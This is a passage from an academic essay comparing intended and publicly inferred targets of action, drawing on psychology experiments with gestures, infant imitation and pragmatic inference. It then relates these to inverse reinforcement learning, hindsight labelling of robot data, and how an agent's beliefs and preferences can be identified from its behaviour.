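Intentionalists who follow Bach can accept the gesture results. On their view, Olivia also intends to talk about the dog she is pointing at, and this secondary intention picks out the Setter. Rostworowski and colleagues therefore ran a second study to test whether people recognise such intentions. After exclusions, 116 participants judged the gesture and description stories and rated how much they agreed with two statements, "Olivia wanted to talk about the Labrador" and "Olivia wanted to talk about whichever dog she pointed at" (or the equivalent for the other stories).

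Most participants again went by the gesture. With a missed gesture, 61.7 per cent said "false" when the claim fitted only the intended object, and 82.2 per cent said "true" when it fitted only the other object. Participants readily agreed that the speaker wanted to talk about the intended object, but they tended not to ascribe the secondary intention to her. Overall, those who ascribed it more strongly were no more likely to go by the gesture or description, and they were less likely to do so when the claim fitted only the intended object. The researchers suspect that some participants tend to agree with any statement in a survey.

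Rostworowski and colleagues conclude that if secondary intentions do fix reference, people mostly don't notice them. That wouldn't refute Bach, whose theory doesn't require hearers to be able to report what guides them. The wording of the statement also weakens the finding as evidence against him. "Whichever dog she pointed at" suggests that Olivia didn't mind which dog she talked about, and she clearly did. Participants may have been rejecting that suggestion rather than the idea that she meant to talk about the Labrador by talking about the dog in front of her finger.

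The study does show that people can distinguish what a speaker intends from what she states. Participants agreed that Olivia wanted to talk about the Labrador, but most still judged her statement by the colour of the Setter. However, they didn't have to work out what she wanted, because it was stated in the story.

### Whose viewpoint did participants take?

Perhaps participants put themselves in James's place. James can't see Olivia's intention, so they may have judged the claim he could reasonably take her to be making. If so, their answers would be evidence about the public target but wouldn't establish what she really referred to. The question "How would you evaluate Olivia's statement in the described situation?" could encourage participants to take James's perspective.

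Rostworowski and colleagues reply that it would be odd for participants to ignore explicit information about the intention if the intention fixes the reference. They also point to the salience stories, where people did use this information although the stories and questions had the same form. Finally, they tried other wordings with the original stories, including "Given all the information, how do you evaluate X's statement?" and "Is what X said true?", and the gesture and description results did not change significantly.

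The new wordings are the best of these replies, but the study was exploratory, and a participant told to use all the information could still think that James's viewpoint is what counts. The appeal to oddness is weaker because it assumes that participants share the intentionalist's view of what matters, which the experiment was meant to test. The salience stories don't help much either, since their results are unstable. A more direct test would have been to ask what James would think Olivia meant.

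The results across stories also give reason to doubt that participants were simply taking James's viewpoint. James can see a chocolate dog and a red dog, so when Olivia points at the red one and says "This dog is chocolate", he could well guess that she has missed. If participants were judging the claim he would charitably take her to be making, many should have said "true". James would have less chance of catching the slip in the cake story, where the speaker points to a sweet cake and calls it sour, or in the chess story, where the two pieces are made of different kinds of wood. Yet which story people read had no significant effect. Participants may therefore have been going by the achieved outcome, the dog Olivia's finger reached, rather than by anyone's best guess about what she meant, but the study wasn't designed to separate these possibilities.

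### Finishing what someone else failed to do

Toddlers sometimes act on an aim that nobody has described to them. In Meltzoff's (1995) *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do things with five unfamiliar objects. The adult pulled at the ends of a small dumbbell, and his hand slipped off. He tried to press a button on a box with a stick, and missed to the left, then to the right, then too high. He failed three times with each object and never marked the failure with words or facial expressions. The child then had 20 seconds with the object.

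| What the children saw (10 children, 5 objects each) | Trials in which they performed the intended act |
|---|---|
| Three failed attempts | 40 of 50 |
| The act performed successfully | 38 of 50 |
| The adult handling the object without attempting the act | 10 of 50 |
| No demonstration | 12 of 50 |

The children who saw only failures also performed the intended act about as quickly as those who had seen it succeed, and Meltzoff found no sign of trial and error on the videotapes. They could have copied the failures instead, since nine of ten children who saw the adult handle the objects in arbitrary ways reproduced at least one of those movements.

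In a second experiment, 60 children watched either a person or a pair of mechanical pincers pull at the dumbbell and slip off. Sixty per cent of those who watched the person then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10 per cent of those who watched the pincers. Meltzoff concludes that 18-month-olds interpret people's movements in terms of goals. He leaves open whether they attribute an intention to the person's mind or only see the act as having a goal. Either would be enough for them to find the intended target in his tasks.

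A child might instead complete the act because the adult has drawn attention to what the objects can do. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) tested this in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"* by adding demonstrations that emphasised the objects' possible uses or their closeness to each other. Within 20 seconds, infants who saw these demonstrations performed as many target acts as those who saw the failed attempts or the full demonstration. When the researchers counted only each infant's first action, those who saw the full demonstration performed the most target acts.

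This weakens the case that the children were reading an intention. Meltzoff's test with pincers only partly addresses the problem, because he used them only with the dumbbell, which has no second object to bring close. The contrast between people and machines may not be sharp either. In *Infants Help a Non-Human Agent* (2013), 40 per cent of infants in the experimental condition moved a non-human agent past a barrier at least once, compared with 23 per cent in the control condition.

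### Copying an odd method

A successful demonstration can also mislead, if an observer copies something that the demonstrator did only because of her circumstances. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) tested whether infants allow for this. An adult switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead while 14-month-olds watched. Her hands were free for some infants, while for others she pretended to be cold and used both hands to hold a blanket around herself. A week later, 69 per cent of the infants who had seen her hands free touched the lamp with their own heads, compared with only 21 per cent of those who had seen her hands occupied. Infants in both groups also used their hands.

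Gergely and colleagues explain the difference by proposing that infants judge whether a method makes sense. If the adult could have used her hands but didn't, infants would infer that using the head has some advantage. If her hands were busy, she had little choice, so infants whose hands are free can use them instead. If this is right, infants can distinguish what a person is trying to do from what her situation forces on her.

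Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, found the same difference, with 10 of 14 infants using their heads in the hands-free group and 4 of 14 in the other. They suspected that the strange sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket distracted infants from what she did with her head. So they had her wear the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up, in which she played ball without using her hands. Her hands were still occupied when she touched the lamp, but 11 of 15 infants now copied her, whereas few should have done so if Gergely and colleagues' explanation were right.

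Beisert and colleagues argue that this rules out the rational explanation, but that conclusion seems too strong. Their other test, which used red smiley faces to try to distract infants from a hands-free demonstration, was inconclusive. Eight of 15 infants copied the head touch, a rate that doesn't differ reliably from that of either original group. Still, the warm-up result is hard to explain if infants were reasoning about why the demonstrator used her head.

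Paulus and colleagues (2011) proposed instead that infants copy an action more readily when the adult's posture matches their own. An infant who leans forward puts her hands on the table for support. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (2017) reports that infants in Paulus and colleagues' experiment copied the head touch most often when the adult's hands were also on the table, even if she was holding a ball in each. Beisert and colleagues object that posture can't explain why infants copied the adult once they were used to the blanket. In a second 2011 paper, Paulus and colleagues proposed that infants' imitation depends on both matching posture and whether the action has an effect. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, argue that the results of that second paper have other explanations.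 The 2017 study found that infants could remember and imitate a new act, but found no evidence that they reasoned about it. Results from other laboratories therefore support the difference between free and occupied hands better than they support the original explanation.

### What adults infer from a look or a point

There is clearer evidence that adults interpret an action by considering what else the person could have done. Bohn and Frank (2025), in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, ran six online experiments with 231 adults. A cartoon animal stands between two tables. One table holds a single toy, and the other holds an identical toy and a different one. The animal turns to the table with two toys and asks for "the dax", a made-up word. If it wanted the toy that is on both tables, it could have made this clear by turning to the table where that toy is alone, so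 it probably wants the other toy.

Participants chose this toy about 80 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. It made no reliable difference whether the animal asked aloud, pointed or merely looked. (When it was silent, a caption still asked participants to give it the toy it wanted.)

The inference depended on what the animal knew. In the ordinary version of the experiment, participants chose the other toy 67 per cent of the time. The figure was only 51 per cent when a barrier hid the single toy from the animal but not from the participants, and 45 per cent when the single toy appeared only after the request. These participants didn't treat the turn as a choice between tables when the animal didn't know it had that choice.

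Bohn and Frank then varied whether the animal meant to turn. In one version it turned because another animal greeted it, and in another because a bell rang. The inference seemed weaker in both, but neither result differed reliably from the ordinary version. In the final version, a tornado picked the animal up and dropped it facing the table with two toys. Participants no longer treated the direction it faced as evidence of what it wanted. They chose the other toy 53 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent when the animal had turned by itself.

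The animal's knowledge falls under a broader notion, common ground, the information that speaker and hearer share and know that they share. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, illustrate it with Anne, who mentions "the man we met yesterday" to Pierre. Pierre may have met many people yesterday, but he knows that Anne doesn't know about most of them, so he can rule them out. Clark, Schreuder and Buttrick (1983), in *Common ground and the understanding of demonstrative reference*, concluded from experiments that hearers generally need common ground with a speaker to understand her demonstratives.

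Common ground is difficult to isolate in an experiment. If a hearer does better with some piece of shared information, it may help just because he has it, whether or not the speaker has it too. *Unconfounding Common Ground* (1997) therefore proposes keeping the information the same and varying only whether it is shared. Bohn and Frank's barrier experiment comes close to this, since participants could always see the single toy and only the animal's view changed. It shows that people consider what a speaker knows, but not that they need full common ground, in which each side also knows what the other knows.

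### Why the results may differ

Olivia's audience relied on her gesture even though the story said it was an accident. By contrast, Meltzoff's toddlers disregarded the adult's slips, and Bohn and Frank's participants ignored a turn that a tornado had caused. The participants differed in many ways, including age, but two differences between the tasks may explain much of the contrast: whether observers can tell that something has gone wrong, and whether the task concerns what someone said or what she wanted.

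| What happens | Do observers know of the mishap? | What they have to do | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olivia points at the wrong dog | Yes, the story says so | Judge whether her statement is true | Go by the dog she pointed at |
| Olivia points at the wrong dog | Yes, the story says so | Judge which dog she wanted to talk about | Choose the dog she had in mind |
| An adult's hand slips off the dumbbell | Yes, they see it slip | Play with the dumbbell | Pull it apart |
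| A tornado turns the animal round | Yes, they see the tornado | Give it the toy it wants | Guess |

This is an interpretation, because none of these experiments varied both the visibility of the mishap and the question. Rostworowski and colleagues' second study comes closest to testing the effect of the question, since the same people gave different answers about the same story, but they had already been told the intention. Király and colleagues' experiment with the swapped objects bears on visibility, since the infants' choice of box depended on whether they knew that the woman could have seen the swap. Older research also suggests that a small signal can be enough. According to *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?* (2016), young children are less likely to copy a successful method if the adult says "Whoops", marking it as an accident, than if she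 says "There".

If the interpretation is right, asking a better question won't help when observers don't know about the mistake. If the cook's friends don't know that someone has swapped her jars, they will say she wants salt even if we ask only what she wants. If they know about the swap, they can say she wants sugar and still agree that she took salt.

People may also know that something went wrong without knowing what was intended. After the tornado, participants had no reason to favour either toy, so they guessed. Meltzoff's adult missed the button on different sides, so the misses together indicated where he was aiming. If the cook's friends see her sleeve catch on the shelf, they know not to conclude that she wants salt, but they may need to see her reach again to tell what she does want.

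## Which target does inverse reinforcement learning infer?

The cook's friends combine what they see her do with what they already know about her. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning turns this reasoning into a calculation. The learner starts with a probability for each goal the cook might have, then updates these probabilities according to how likely her behaviour would be under each goal.

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir argue that a learner should spread its probability over candidate reward functions, because behaviour usually contains too little information to single one out. In their example, an agent keeps choosing an action that may take it to any of three states, and any one of those states could carry the reward.

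The probabilities the learner starts with are called the prior. If nothing is known about the task, the prior can assign equal probability to all reward functions within some range. If the task probably has a few goal states, the prior can assign higher probability to reward functions that are high in a few states and low everywhere else.

The likelihood is the probability of the observed behaviour under a given goal. It comes from the demonstrator model, the assumed rule by which a person's goals and beliefs produce her actions. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator tries to maximise her total reward and keeps the same policy throughout. The learner therefore treats each action as separate evidence and multiplies the actions' probabilities.

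Bayes' theorem combines the prior and the likelihood into the posterior, which is the learner's probability for each goal after it has seen the behaviour:

P(goal | behaviour) = P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal) / P(behaviour)

The denominator is the same for every goal and only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the most probable goal is the one with the highest product of prior and likelihood.

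### The Boltzmann rule

Ramachandran and Amir still need a formula for the likelihood. They use one of a kind familiar from physics, the Boltzmann rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value). The value of an action is the total reward the person can expect if she takes it and then acts as well as possible. In full:

P(action) = exp(β × value of that action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

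β measures how reliably the cook chooses the better action. Suppose the right ingredient is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0. If β is 0, she picks a jar at random. She picks the right jar 73 per cent of the time if β is 1, 90 per cent if it is about 2.2, and more than 99 per cent if it is 5. The rule also predicts that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, because a larger difference in value has the same effect as a larger β.

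This lets the learner cope with demonstrators who make mistakes. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two imperfect demonstrators. One had not finished learning its task, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method recovered their reward functions more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. But unlike the cook, both demonstrators always knew which state they were in.

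The formula uses each action's value in the world as it actually is. Because the left jar now holds salt, reaching left is the better action for someone who wants salt, whatever β is. A lower β makes the learner less confident that the cook wants salt, and at 0 her reach gives no evidence about her goal. But if salt and sugar were equally likely to begin with, no positive β makes sugar the more probable goal. The Boltzmann rule can account for a sleeve that catches on the shelf, but to account for swapped jars, the learner must also model what the cook believes.

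Russell's original definition of IRL allowed for this. As Ramachandran and Amir report it, the learner has measurements of the agent's behaviour and sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. A record of the cook's sensory inputs would show that she never looked at the jars. But when Ramachandran and Amir restate the definition for a Markov decision process, they mention only the agent's policy and how actions change the state. Their version has no sensory inputs, since the policy responds to the true state, which the agent is assumed to know.

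### Maximum-entropy IRL

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed a different approach to model the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by features, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of left turns, and assumed that a driver's reward is a weighted sum of these features.

Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee holds for any learner whose routes have the same features on average as the driver's, but many ways of choosing routes meet this condition. Ziebart and colleagues pick the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability over routes as evenly as the match allows. They show that the probability of a route is then proportional to exp(total reward of the route), at least when actions have predictable effects. To find the reward's feature weights, the learner raises the weight of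 any feature that the drivers' routes contain more of on average than its current weights predict, lowers the weight of any they contain less of, and repeats this until the averages match.

This resembles the Boltzmann rule, but it compares whole routes, whereas Ramachandran and Amir's version compares the actions available at each step. Ziebart and colleagues show the difference with three equally good routes, two of which begin along the same road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. The step-by-step rule gives each of the two roads out of the first junction a probability of one half, so the two routes that share a road get a quarter each and the third route gets a half. The same drive can therefore be stronger evidence for a goal under one model than under the other. In practice the difference was modest. On 7,403 taxi trips held back for testing, the most likely route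 under their model overlapped with the real one for 78.8 per cent of its distance, compared with 77.3 per cent under the step-by-step rule.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that the original method is biased towards risky actions when actions have uncertain effects, because it counts the randomness of the world as part of the entropy. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, counts only the randomness in the person's own choices. It models her as if she wanted to maximise her reward plus a bonus for varying what she does. This again gives a step-by-step Boltzmann rule, but the value of an action now includes the bonuses she can expect later.

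Maximum-entropy methods return a single reward function, whereas Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to every candidate. If the prior is flat and both use the same demonstrator model, that single function lies at the peak of the Bayesian posterior. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple settings, while methods based on maximum causal entropy could handle much larger problems, such as continuous control of simulated robots.

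The maximum-entropy approach treats the cook's mistake in the same way. The features describe what ends up in the bowl. Suppose that the jars stay swapped and she takes salt on nine mornings in ten. To match this outcome, the learner has to give salt a weight about 2.2 higher than sugar, the same number that made her 90 per cent reliable above. It therefore infers that she wants salt. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, found a similar problem in simulation. Maximum causal entropy IRL learned the wrong rewards when the simulated user had false beliefs about the effects of their actions and the algorithm assumed that those beliefs were true.

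Economists derived the same choice rule from different assumptions. In their models, a person always takes the option that is best for her at that moment, but each option's value includes a small private shock that outsiders can't observe, such as a passing craving or one jar being easier to reach that day. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that, with suitable scaling, this model and the one with a bonus for variety predict exactly the same behaviour. We therefore can't tell from any record of states and actions whether an odd choice was random or had a private reason.

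Neither explanation fits the cook. As Rawat and Rust explain, the economists' models account for apparently random choices by assuming that the person sees something the observer doesn't, but in the kitchen the reverse is true.

### One reach for a jar

This example, with invented numbers, shows how much the inference depends on what the learner assumes about the cook's beliefs. The cook wants either sugar or salt, and the learner initially considers them equally likely. The cook reaches for the jar she believes holds what she wants with probability 0.9, and for the other jar with probability 0.1. The left jar now holds salt and the right jar holds sugar, and she reaches for the left one.

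Suppose the learner assumes that she knows the present layout. If she wanted salt, she would reach left with probability 0.9. If she wanted sugar, she would reach left only by a slip, with probability 0.1. Since the priors are equal, the posterior for salt is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9.

Now suppose that the learner gives a probability of 0.8 to her having an outdated belief, so that she thinks the sugar is still on the left. There are two ways she could have reached left while wanting sugar. Either her belief is outdated and she reached for the jar she meant to, or she knows the layout and slipped:

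P(left | sugar) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

There are also two ways she could have reached left while wanting salt. Either her belief is outdated and she slipped, or she knows the layout and reached for the jar she meant to:

P(left | salt) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

The posterior for sugar is therefore 0.74. In general it is 0.1 + 0.8q, where q is the probability that her belief is outdated.

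| Probability that her belief is outdated | Posterior for sugar | Posterior for salt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The learner infers that she wants sugar if it assigns a probability above 0.5 to her belief being outdated. This threshold is 0.5 only because the priors are equal. If the learner sees a cake recipe on the counter and starts with a probability of 0.8 for sugar, the threshold drops to 0.125. If it starts with more than 0.9, it infers that she wants sugar even if it is certain that she knows the layout, and it explains her reach as a slip.

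The reach tells the learner nothing about whether her belief is outdated. With equal priors, she is as likely to reach left with an outdated belief as with a correct one, so a learner that began with 0.8 still has 0.8 afterwards. The figure has to come from somewhere else, such as having seen the swap or having noticed that she didn't look. (How far more behaviour could help is a separate question.)

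### Whose conclusion does the learner reach?

IRL tries to infer the intended target, which is the reward function that the demonstrator herself is trying to maximise. But a learner that assumes the cook knows what is in the jars concludes, as her friends do and for the same reason, that she wants salt. In general, two reasoners with the same prior, demonstrator model and observations must reach the same posterior, so if the learner shares all three with competent observers, its best estimate of the intended target is the public target.

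This isn't a flaw in the algorithm. The friends are also trying to work out what the cook wants, and they reason well from what they know. We can't expect a learner with the same information to do better.

The learner has to share the friends' prior, including their list of possible goals. The friends assume that people who are cooking want ingredients. A robot that starts with a flat prior over all reward functions might infer "the left jar", which is neither the public target nor the intended one. So IRL infers the public target only if its designers have given it roughly the expectations that people have of one another.

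A learner that knows more than the friends can reach a different conclusion. Suppose the robot watched someone swap the jars while the cook and her friends were out of the room. It can then infer that the cook's belief about the jars is probably outdated and that she wants sugar. The robot has recovered the intended target, but its model doesn't contain the public one. The model has variables for what she wants and what she believes about the jars, but none for what her friends would conclude.

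The robot may still need to know what the friends infer. They might buy her more salt, for instance, and the robot can't predict this from the fact that she wants sugar. It has to repeat the calculation with the friends' prior and their assumption that she knows the layout, which gives salt a probability of 0.9. The calculation is easy in this invented example, but in a real case the robot would need to find out what the observers saw and what they assume about the cook. That may be as hard as finding out what the cook believes.

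The less-informed learner's answer, "salt", matches the public target only as long as the learner, like the cook's friends, doesn't know about the swap. The learner is estimating what the cook wants, so if it later finds out about the swap, it will change its answer to "sugar", even though the friends, who still don't know, will go on saying "salt".

### A formal definition of the public target

The calculation suggests a formal definition. The public target of a demonstration is the goal with the highest posterior probability for a competent observer who has the openly available information:

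public target = the goal g that maximises P(g | behaviour, open information)

This posterior uses the observer's prior and model of the demonstrator. In the kitchen example, the public target changes from salt to sugar once the open information includes the swap.

The definition is based on an estimation method already used in IRL. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the peak of the posterior as the learner's estimate of the reward function, and show that most earlier IRL algorithms fit this description. Ramachandran and Amir had already shown this for Ng and Russell's algorithm, provided the demonstrator acts optimally and the learner knows her whole policy. The definition here differs only in using an observer's posterior instead of the learner's.

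Ramachandran and Amir also warn against relying on the posterior's peak. Posteriors in IRL typically have several peaks, so they consider an average more representative. They prove that the policy that is optimal for the average reward function has the lowest expected loss. Using the average is good advice for a robot that has to act, but it would be an odd way to describe what people take the cook to want, since someone unsure whether she wants sugar or salt doesn't conclude that she wants a mixture.

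The peak can also depend on how finely we divide the goals. Suppose an observer gives sugar a probability of 0.6 and salt 0.4. If we split sugar into caster and granulated, with 0.3 each, salt becomes the peak, although her beliefs haven't changed. The definition therefore needs a fixed list of goals, described at the level of detail that matters for the task.

Observers may also disagree. If only one friend saw the swap, we could define a separate public target for each friend, or we could use only the information that everyone in the room has, which makes the public target salt. Either choice is reasonable as long as we state it.

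The public target is harder to identify when observers have the same information but make different assumptions. Suppose two friends assign a probability of 0.4 to the cook's belief being outdated, while a third, who knows how absent-minded she is, is certain of it. By the formula above, their probabilities for sugar are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.9. A majority vote gives salt, but the average is 0.58, which gives sugar. The definition does not determine which of these is the public target, so it seems better to report the three posteriors than to insist on a single answer. If the posterior is flat, as it effectively was for Bohn and Frank's participants after the tornado, there is no public target.

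### Asking people what they see

We can ask observers what they conclude instead of calculating it. In hindsight instruction labelling, annotators watch a recording of behaviour and write the instruction it seems to follow. A learner can then use these labels as targets.

In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) used such labels to teach a robot arm. Crowd workers described a few thousand recordings of earlier robot activity, much of it unskilled. The researchers then trained a classifier that takes an instruction, an image from the start of the activity and a later image, and estimates whether the change between the two images fulfils the instruction. The classifier serves as a reward function. The robot predicts where various movements would lead and chooses the ones that score highest. A real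 arm completed five tasks this way, including "open the right drawer".

These labels record the achieved outcome, not the public target. Nair and colleagues rely on them to describe the task that the robot completes in the recording, whether or not anyone meant it to. Their method can learn from random movements, which have no intention behind them, and "doing nothing" is an acceptable label. An annotator who labelled the cook's reach this way would write "put salt in the bowl", even in the kitchen where the friends watch the swap and the public target is sugar. Such labels would also miss the goal that Meltzoff's toddlers understood. The dumbbell is still in one piece when the adult's hands slip off it, so nobody could truthfully write "pull the dumbbell apart".

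Other projects give annotators similar tasks. *Android in the Wild* (2023) asks people to label short stretches of recorded phone use by their result, such as "disable airplane mode" rather than "tap airplane mode". *Interactive Language* (2022) leaves more to the annotators, who watch a long video, decide where each action begins and ends, and describe it in their own words. *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022) departs furthest from the original intention, because it replaces an instruction the robot failed to follow with one that fits what the robot did. This makes sense for teaching a robot what instructions mean, since a failed attempt to touch the green cube may be a good example of touching the red one, but it makes less sense for finding out what a person wanted.

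In 2025 and 2026, several projects used AI models to write the labels. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) uses more than 100,000 hours of recorded robot-style movements and describes manual labelling as prohibitive at that scale, so a model describes how the grippers and objects move in each segment. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model receives the video of a failed run and a list of the objects in the scene, and writes an instruction that the run did fulfil. *Tiresias* (2026) prompts a model to write navigation instructions for recorded movements in Minecraft. *Actions as Language* (2025) stays closer to the original intention, because its annotating model also receives the instruction the robot was given.

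Model-written labels raise a further problem, since the public target depends on what competent people would conclude. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes the same shift from human to model annotation in datasets that pair images or video with text. It warns that models may invent objects, misstate the relations between them or use generic language. A learner trained on such labels may acquire a target that no human observer would have named.

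Some projects concerned with intent still use human annotators. In *HEIR* (2026), annotators use a person's speech and gaze, along with the scene, to work out what she is asking a robot to do. They also record whether the robot could see the object she meant when she asked, which captures a difference between what she and the robot could see. These labels come much closer to the intended target, but they rely on her having said what she wanted, which the cook doesn't do.

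Comparing original instructions with hindsight labels would show how often the two differ. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026) collected data for such a comparison in *Instructions Before Actions*, but have not yet reported how the labels compare. They recorded drives together with the directions that a navigation app or a passenger gave before each turn, and four people later labelled the same videos. Unlike the passenger, these annotators can see how each manoeuvre ends. If a driver misses a left turn, the passenger's instruction is still "turn left", but an annotator may well write "go straight on".

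To measure the public target, researchers would have to give annotators exactly the information a bystander had and ask them to label what the person was trying to do instead of what she did. Asking annotators how confident they are would also help. If ten annotators each think it 74 per cent likely that the cook wants sugar, they will all write "sugar", and their labels will look the same as if they were certain.

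## Can behaviour alone separate the intended target from the public one?

Suppose the cook reaches for the left jar three mornings in a row. She tastes nothing, and nobody mentions the swap. Her friends assume she knows what the jars hold, so they consider each reach nine times as likely if she wants salt as if she wants sugar. After one reach, they are 90 per cent sure she wants salt. After three, the odds are 9 × 9 × 9 to 1, or 729 to 1, so her friends are 99.9 per cent sure.

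A learner that gives a probability of 0.8 to her having an outdated belief watches the same three mornings. Its probability for sugar is 0.74 after the first morning and 0.80 after the third, and will still be 0.80 after the thousandth. The table shows why, assuming her belief about the jars doesn't change.

| What the cook wants and believes | Probability at the start | Chance of reaching left each morning | Probability after three reaches left |
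|---|---|---|---|
| Wants sugar, outdated belief | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.799 |
| Wants sugar, knows the layout | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.0003 |
| Wants salt, outdated belief | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Wants salt, knows the layout | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.200 |

Three reaches almost rule out a cook who would have to slip every morning. The cook probably either wants sugar and has an outdated belief, or wants salt and knows the layout. Both kinds of cook reach left with probability 0.9, so each further reach multiplies their probabilities by the same number and the ratio between them stays at 4 to 1. That ratio comes from the learner's prior on her belief, which is 0.8 for outdated and 0.2 for correct. If the prior had been 0.2 for an outdated belief, the same evidence would have led the learner to settle on a probability of 0.20 that she wants sugar.

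The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the general point that if two theories agree on every possible observation, no data will ever change their relative probability, though one may be less likely to begin with. The choice between them hardly matters for prediction, since either theory will do, but it matters a good deal when a robot is about to fetch the cook an ingredient.

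### A morning that would help

To choose between the two explanations, the robot needs a morning on which they predict different behaviour. With the lids on they predict the same behaviour, so watching more such mornings doesn't help. Suppose someone takes the lids off while the cook is watching, so that she knows which jar is which, whatever she believed before. If she then takes the sugar, the robot's probability for sugar rises from 0.80 to 0.97. If she takes the salt, it falls to 0.31, and if she takes the salt again on a second morning with the lids off, it falls to about 0.05.

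Moving the jars without the cook's knowledge is less reliable. Suppose someone quietly returns them to their old places. A cook who wants sugar and works from habit still reaches left. A cook who wants salt and checks the jars every time now reaches right, which would reveal her target. But a cook who wants salt and hasn't checked since the jars were moved back also reaches left, so her behaviour looks the same as that of the cook who wants sugar. The change has to affect what the cook believes, and the surest way to do that is to let her see it.

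Behaviour after feedback can also separate the intended target from the public one. If she tastes the cake, grimaces and reaches right the next morning, she probably wanted sugar all along.

### Preferences and beliefs together

Taking off the lids helps because a choice depends on what a person wants and on what she believes, and an observer sees only the combined effect. Let b be the cook's probability that the left jar holds sugar and the right one salt, rather than the other way round. Let d be how much more she values sugar than salt. Then:

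expected value of reaching left = b × value of sugar + (1 − b) × value of salt

expected value of reaching right = (1 − b) × value of sugar + b × value of salt

difference = (2b − 1) × d

Under the Boltzmann rule, the chance that she reaches left depends only on β × (2b − 1) × d. If a cook is 90 per cent sure that the sugar is on the left and values it 1 more than salt, (2b − 1) × d is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If she is 90 per cent sure that the salt is on the left and values salt 1 more than sugar, it is (−0.8) × (−1), which is also 0.8. It is 0.8 again if she is certain that the sugar is on the left but values it only 0.8 more. If these cooks have the same β, no record of their reaches for closed jars can tell them apart.

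Behaviour can separate the two targets if we observe her on some mornings with the lids on and on others with the lids off. With the lids off, she can see where the sugar is, so b is known and we can calculate β × d from her choices. With the lids on, her choices give us β × (2b − 1) × d. Dividing this by β × d gives 2b − 1, and from that we get her belief, b. If she takes the sugar 90 per cent of the time with the lids off, and the left jar 80 per cent of the time with them on, she must have thought it about 82 per cent likely that the sugar was on the left. The mornings with the lids on have to come first, since she can't forget what she has seen. The calculation also assumes that she prefers one ingredient to the other, and that her tastes and her reliability stay the same.

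Even when we know an agent's goal, its behaviour in one setting doesn't reveal all the beliefs that will matter in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this for an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Observers know which outcome the system tries to maximise, and it correctly predicts what each treatment does for its present patients. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two possible internal models agree on everything observed so far but differ on what would happen if another drug fixed every patient's blood pressure at the same level. In one model, A would then succeed for one patient in five and B for four in five. In the other, A would succeed for four in five and B for two in five. The system's past choices don't show which model it uses, so observers can't tell which treatment it will choose.

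Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when observers can rule out an action in the new setting. Roughly, this is easier if the new condition was already common in the old data. The cook's friends, for example, could rule out an action more easily if she had often baked with the lids off.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Now suppose the learner knows exactly what the cook believes. Her behaviour still doesn't single out one reward function. Ng, Harada and Russell described the best-known reason in 1999, under the name of potential-based shaping. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward for each step as follows:

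new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

Here γ is the discount, the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the cook earns 1 for tipping sugar into the bowl. Suppose also that the state of holding the jar has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0. Picking up the jar now earns 9, and tipping out the sugar earns 1 − 10 = −9. These rewards make it look as if she loves holding jars and hates baking. But the total for both steps, with the second discounted, is 9 − 8.1 = 0.9, the same as before. Holding the jar for ever earns 9 at first and then loses 1 at every step, which comes to 0 after discounting, also the same as before.

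The proof applies the same cancellation to a whole sequence. The amount added when she enters a state is subtracted, suitably discounted, when she leaves it. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and her actions don't affect it. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and so does the value of every action available in a given state, so a Boltzmann demonstrator's behaviour doesn't change either. The proof requires a constant discount and, for tasks that never end, a discount below 1 and bounded potentials.

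Shaping written this way does not change how a reward-maximising robot acts, in this kitchen or any other. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change it either.

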